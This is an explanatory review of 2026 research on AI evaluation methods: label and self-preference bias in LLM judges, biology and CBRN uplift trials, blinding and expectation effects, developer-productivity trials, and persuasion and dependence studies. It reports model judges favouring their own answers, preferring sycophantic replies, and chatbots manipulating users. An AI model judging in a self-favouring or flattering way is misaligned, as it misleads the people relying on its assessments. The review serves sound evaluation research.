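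Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about what happens when a judge assesses its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, to remove differences in writing style, and then rate the selections from 1 to 7. When the selections weren't labelled as the judge's own or another model's, most judges gave their own higher scores on average. This preference disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

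The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, regardless of who had actually made the selection, and the effect had the same direction for all ten judges. In a second test, with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

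In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) found that AI models favored their own answers to medical questions, and that showing the models' names did not increase this preference. Eight models answered 620 questions from physicians, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was nearly three positions. When the researchers repeated the test on 200 of the questions with the names visible, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions.

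Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. The medical answers contained each model's own wording and choice of evidence, which the same model may favour as a judge even without recognising the answer as its own. Chae and colleagues deliberately removed the wording. They also labelled the work explicitly as the judge's own, while a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies it that way only if the judge can recognise the name as its own.

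Names could have had a large effect on the rankings in Ansari and colleagues' study even though the measured change was small. They compared each judge with the other judges, so any effect that all judges share cancels out. Suppose that a judge ranks its own model's answer third and the others rank it fourth on average. If the model's name has a good reputation, every judge may move the answer up one position when the name is shown, but the measured self-preference would still be one position. The results are therefore compatible with those of Saraf and colleagues.

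Model judges may be less sensitive to labels than people are. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source cues biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they biased language models' judgements. But in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, model judges preferred sycophantic replies about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A company that replaced its human raters with a model to avoid the effects of reputation could end up with a more flattering chatbot.

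Hiding names from a model judge is easy and removes the effect of the label. It does not remove a judge's preference for answers like its own. To address that, Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. Sun, Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may have learned their sensitivity to labels from human preference data. Models could equally have learned it from pretraining text, which contains many people's opinions about human and machine writing. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help distinguish these explanations.

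## Safety studies with human participants

Preference data affect how a chatbot behaves, while safety studies with human participants can affect whether a company releases it and with which safeguards. These studies test whether a model gives people dangerous abilities, whether it can manipulate them and whether they come to depend on it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that evaluators rarely measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with conventional tools. They mostly run the model through fixed tests, have outsiders annotate its output or hire people to attack it.

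Uplift studies measure how much access to an AI model helps people perform a task. In Anthropic's own trials, Claude models gave novices notable help with planning to acquire biological weapons. This result contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

Nearly all participants in such a study know whether they have the AI, so those with it may work more enthusiastically and those without it may give up sooner.

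### Two biology trials

Two uplift studies from February 2026 gave novices access to either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Zhang and colleagues ran one, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the other in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Work | Hard questions and computer tasks, up to 13 hours each | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
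| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with language models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% completed the core tasks with language models, 6.6% without (*p* = 0.76) |
| Blinding | Participants knew their condition; the staff who collected the data saw no results until the end | Participants knew their condition; investigators and assessors did not |

The results are compatible, because a model can answer questions well and still be of limited use to someone with no laboratory experience. The laboratory result is also imprecise, because only nine people completed the core tasks. It is consistent with language models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. A later analysis by Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

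Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased their estimate. The design allowed for such bias. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without the models, so they may have treated the tasks without AI as the less important half of the study. Kloft and colleagues' participants may have done the same when they read on the screen that the sham AI was off. Zhang and colleagues' instructions also encouraged people to use the models when they had them.

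Expectations are still unlikely to explain most of a fourfold difference. If the true ratio were 2, low motivation would have had to cut the scores of people without the models by more than half (2 / 4.16 = 0.48). The sham-AI experiments found changes in performance of about 1%, or no detectable change. However, those tasks took seconds, and people can lose much more motivation over 13 hours.

### Whether a placebo exists

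Zhang and colleagues say they could not blind participants because "no placebo for LLM treatment exists". This is correct if a placebo must both be useless and pass for a real LLM during hours of conversation.

A control doesn't have to be useless to reduce the difference in expectations, though. Researchers could present an older model as the new one, as suggested earlier. This is arguably the better comparison for many release decisions, since the older model is already public and the company wants to know what the new one would add.

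A study that gives one group an older, weaker model still needs an internet-only group, because the older model may itself be dangerous. With all three groups, the study can put bounds on the strong model's real uplift. Suppose that people solve 20% of problems with the internet, 30% with the weak model and 55% with the strong one. Expectation explains little of the 25-point difference between the two models. The 10-point difference between the weak model and the internet combines the weak model's real help with the effect of simply having an AI. If neither effect is negative, the strong model's real uplift over the internet is between 25 and 35 points, whereas a study without the weak-model group would report 35.

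The assumption can fail. A weak model that gives wrong answers may leave people worse off than the internet would, so the real uplift could be below 25 points. Participants may also work out that their model is weak, especially over eight weeks. Researchers could ask them early on how good they think it is, before its answers have much effect on their scores.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests another kind of control, a "placeholder" interface that looks the same but has its AI features switched off. This prevents researchers from mistaking the benefit of a better-designed interface for the benefit of AI. It doesn't control for expectations, because participants can tell that the AI is off.

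### Which way the bias runs

Expectations can make uplift look larger or smaller than it is:

measured uplift = real uplift + (effect of expectations with the AI − effect of expectations without it)

Suppose the real uplift is 10 points. If enthusiasm adds 2 points to the AI group's score and disappointment lowers the control group's by 3, the measured uplift will be 15. If the control group instead gains 4 points by working harder to show that it can manage without AI, the measured uplift will be 8. The guidelines list both control-group reactions as threats to a trial, calling the first "resentful demoralization" and the second "compensatory rivalry".

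Trust in the model complicates this. Let *h* be the share of questions a person would get right alone, *m* the share the model gets right, and *f* the share on which the person adopts the model's answer. If people adopt right and wrong answers equally often, and the questions they get right alone are no different from the rest, then

score = *h* + *f* · (*m* − *h*)

so the uplift is *f* · (*m* − *h*). The table shows what happens to a person who would get 20% right alone.

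| | Adopts half of the answers | Adopts 80% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good model (60% right) | 40% | 52% |
| Poor model (10% right) | 15% | 12% |

High expectations make people adopt more of a model's answers. This raises measured uplift where the model does better than the person would have done alone, and lowers it where the model does worse.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices who used them. Those novices would have done better by copying the models' answers, so too much trust was probably not their main problem. They may have rejected correct answers or asked for help poorly. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and trusting those answers would have wasted time and materials.

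The two studies are therefore open to different doubts. Enthusiastic AI users and discouraged controls could have exaggerated the uplift that Zhang and colleagues found, but they cannot explain why Hong and colleagues found no significant uplift. In that study, rivalry among the controls or distrust among participants who had the models, for example, could have hidden a real benefit. A hidden uplift matters more for safety because it gives false reassurance, while an exaggerated one may lead to needless restrictions.

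Hong and colleagues found that between the second week and the eighth, people with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that language models would have helped. That belief could have discouraged the control group, but there is little sign that it did. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, and they were about equally likely to miss the attendance requirement (12 of 76 people without language models and 13 of 77 with them). However, people may not report their effort accurately, and they can attend every session without trying very hard.

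Researchers disagree about whether expectation is a bias here. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. They conclude that blinding participants is often infeasible, and that researchers have to choose between treating expectation as a confound and treating it as part of realistic AI use. Someone who wants to misuse a model will also have expectations about it, and if enthusiasm keeps them working for an extra month, that enthusiasm is part of the danger. But it comes from the model's reputation, which may change after the study. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well participants can use AI now with how well they might use the same model in a few years.

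### What blind scoring leaves in

Scorers who do not know which participants had AI cannot favour either group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested whether a model helped non-experts with written plans related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts rated the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Some ratings were estimates of a plan's chance of success, which leave room for opinion. A scorer who recognises a chatbot's style may still guess which group produced the plan.

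Blind scoring also cannot correct a comparison that is unequal for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues had three groups. One planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The other two worked on the first day only, one with the model and one without. To measure how much the model improves an existing plan, the researchers compared the first group's plans from the two days. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so the measured improvement includes whatever a second day of work would have achieved anyway, plus any extra effort from people who saw that the researchers hoped for an improvement. A placebo trial with no untreated group has the same gap. The comparison between people who planned from scratch with and without the model does not have this problem.

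Staff can bias a study before anyone scores it. In a pilot by Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, an expert offered help to participants who got stuck, such as help writing another prompt for the chatbot. An expert who helps with prompts must know who has the chatbot, and may give more or earlier help to participants who seem likely to succeed. Three of the five people with the chatbot finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, a little extra help for one person could change the result, and the researchers say the study was too small for statistical conclusions.

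The largest remaining problem is effort, because a blind scorer can't tell why an answer is poor. The guidelines recommend recording how long people work, how often they are idle and how many times they revise, then reporting the results with and without an adjustment for time. The adjusted figure can mislead when the AI itself changes how long people work. For example, people with AI might work for ten hours and people without it for six because the AI keeps them from getting stuck. The extra four hours would then be part of the AI's effect, and adjusting for time would remove that part.

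Paying both groups for good results is a more direct way to equalise effort, but it gives control participants a reason to cheat by using a chatbot at home, a problem that drug trials seldom face. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people doing written tasks by the hour, with no bonus, so that they had little reason to cheat. But people without a bonus also have little reason to persist when they feel disadvantaged. Hong and colleagues had participants use the study's own laptops, which blocked language models for the control group. Only four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI to help them study.

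### What reporting standards ask

Readers of a safety report often cannot tell how an uplift study dealt with participants' expectations. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that model cards may not even reveal whether participants had a day or a week to complete the task.

The randomised-trial guidelines would improve matters. Of their 33 recommendations, five bear on expectations:

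- Report separately whether participants, staff, assessors and analysts were blinded, and say so if blinding was impossible.
- Make the interfaces the same apart from the AI.
- Justify the choice of control, which may be a placebo interface, and address novelty and differences in motivation.
- Record attitudes to AI, earlier use of it and motivation before assigning people to groups.
- If the study deceives people, get an ethics board's approval and explain the deception afterwards.

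The bias in an uplift study mostly arises from what participants expect once they learn which group they are in. Attitudes recorded before assignment show whether the groups started out alike but don't capture these later expectations, so it would help to ask participants again just after assignment how well they expect to do. Under the guidelines, researchers should publish their instructions to participants, so readers could at least see what participants were told about the AI.

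*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how companies report tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions. The template covers whether human graders were blinded. The standard also covers how researchers motivated the experts whose scores serve as a comparison, because an unmotivated expert makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The same reasoning also applies to the control group in an uplift study.

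An appendix to the standard gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends incentives that resemble a real attacker's motivation and suggests giving any training in AI to both groups, as Hong and colleagues did. It has no item on whether participants were blinded or what they expected. A company could therefore follow the standard closely and still leave readers unable to judge whether participants' expectations biased the results.

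### Developers who felt faster

The clearest gap between perceived and measured benefit comes from a 2025 randomised trial of 16 experienced open-source developers, run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%).

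When METR published the trial, it considered leaving the slowdown out of the headline and emphasising only the gap between expectation and result (METR, 2025). The gap is the more relevant finding here. The developers' belief hardly changed after months of experience with the tasks, so people's own reports of how much AI helps them can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down.

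The trial does not show that expectation caused the mistake, because METR did not vary what the developers expected. Another possible explanation is that waiting for a model to write code is less tiring than writing it, and people confuse less effort with less time. The developers also knew when they were using AI, which could have affected how they worked. But if they had worked with less energy on the tasks without AI, those tasks would have taken longer, and the measured slowdown would be smaller than the real one.

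METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, expectations affected who took part and which tasks they did. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the returning developers (from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR does not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

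Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30, an average of 18.5%. If the developer holds back 20 of the tasks on which AI helps most, the estimate from the remaining 80 falls to 10.6%.

METR concludes that its figures are probably a lower bound. This assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can. But developers could be too optimistic overall and still rank their tasks correctly. Random assignment does not remove this selection bias, because people decide whether to take part and which tasks to submit before it happens. Uplift studies in biology may have the same problem as more people come to see working without AI as pointless.

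Such estimates matter for safety because companies want to know how much AI is accelerating AI research, and they find out partly by asking their staff. Anthropic has published several such surveys, the largest with 132 people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and, depending on the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. When asked about March 2025, during the first trial, the median respondent estimated 1.3 times as much value. By contrast, the developers in that trial were slower with AI at the time, although they were not the same people as the survey respondents and the trial measured speed rather than value.

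METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate or led them to overcorrect, and METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample is a poor guide to workers in general.

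### Consent forms and warnings

In a study of manipulation, the information participants need to give consent can change the result. A consent form with the warning "this chatbot may try to manipulate you" primes participants. They may read the chatbot's replies more critically, or they may report manipulation because they have learned that the study is about it.

In experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political views. A safety study that put the same warning in everyone's consent form might report a shift of about 4.4 points for a chatbot that would move unwarned users by 8.4. Random assignment within the study would not reveal this underestimate, because all participants would have read the same form.

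Participants' beliefs about their partner can also matter. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4 without telling them which. About three-quarters of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. People who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its position. However, the researchers did not assign that belief, and people who found themselves agreeing with their opponent may have preferred to think they had lost to a machine.

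In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a language model argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human expert. Confidence in the belief fell by similar amounts in both groups. The source label may therefore not matter much for arguments based on facts, even though it clearly affects ratings of empathy.

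| Study | What participants were told | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Nothing about motives, or a general warning | The warning roughly halved persuasion |
| Smith and colleagues | No warning, or a notice during the chat and labels on manipulative replies | Movement towards the chatbot's position fell from 15.3 points to 3.3 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Not told whether the opponent was a person or an AI | More agreement among people who believed it was an AI |
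| Boissin and colleagues | That the model was an AI, or that it was a human expert | No significant difference |

The first two results are much larger than the last, perhaps because a warning about motives gives people a reason to doubt what they read, while the word "AI" alone does not.

Researchers cannot omit the risks from a consent form, but they can describe them in general terms and use the authorised deception that Miller and colleagues propose. They can also show a random part of the sample a more specific warning, to measure how much the warning changes the result and so how much a study that warns everyone might understate the risk. Researchers should ask about manipulation last, after they have measured any change in belief or behaviour.

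### Dependence on a chatbot

Studies of dependence have a similar problem over a longer period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

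People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Those who trusted it more also tended to become more dependent. Neither pattern establishes cause, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how long to talk and how much to trust it. Loneliness may, for example, lead people to talk to a chatbot for longer. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also could not compare users with people who had no chatbot.

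Researchers could follow up the finding about trust by randomly assigning people to use the same chatbot, described either as a companion or as a text-completion program, and measuring their dependence a month later. If trust leads to dependence, the companion group should become more dependent, provided that the description changes how much people trust the chatbot. The priming experiments described earlier mostly measured reactions within a single session, too short a time to test this prediction.

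A questionnaire that asks whether someone would miss the chatbot may suggest that people do, especially if the consent form has mentioned dependence. The consent form could also make people use the chatbot less, so reported dependence might rise while actual dependence falls. Records of how long people talk to the chatbot, and of whether they return once they are no longer asked to, would be harder to influence in this way, although heavy use is not always dependence.

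### Testing the description along with the model

Companies usually release a chatbot with a name, an advertisement and an introductory screen, and another company may build it into an app and call it a friend. A study that describes the chatbot in neutral wording can miss how this presentation affects users.

Suppose a company will not release a chatbot that moves users' beliefs by more than 6 points out of 100. It tests its old and new models, describing each to participants in two different ways, with these invented results.

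| Description | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| "An AI chatbot" | 4 | 5 |
| "A companion that cares about you" | 5 | 9 |

Both models pass with the neutral description, but the new model fails with the friendly description that users will see. The friendly wording adds one point to the old model's effect and four to the new model's. This could happen if the new model responds more warmly to users who trust it.

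If the company tested only the second description, it would know that the new model moves users by 9 points, but not that changing the advertisement could bring the figure down to 5. It also could not predict the effect if another company offered the same model under a plainer name. The neutral result helps separate the model's effect from the description's, and the result under the real description is the one to compare with the limit. If other companies can write their own descriptions, the evaluators should also test the description that would inspire the most trust among those the companies could plausibly use.
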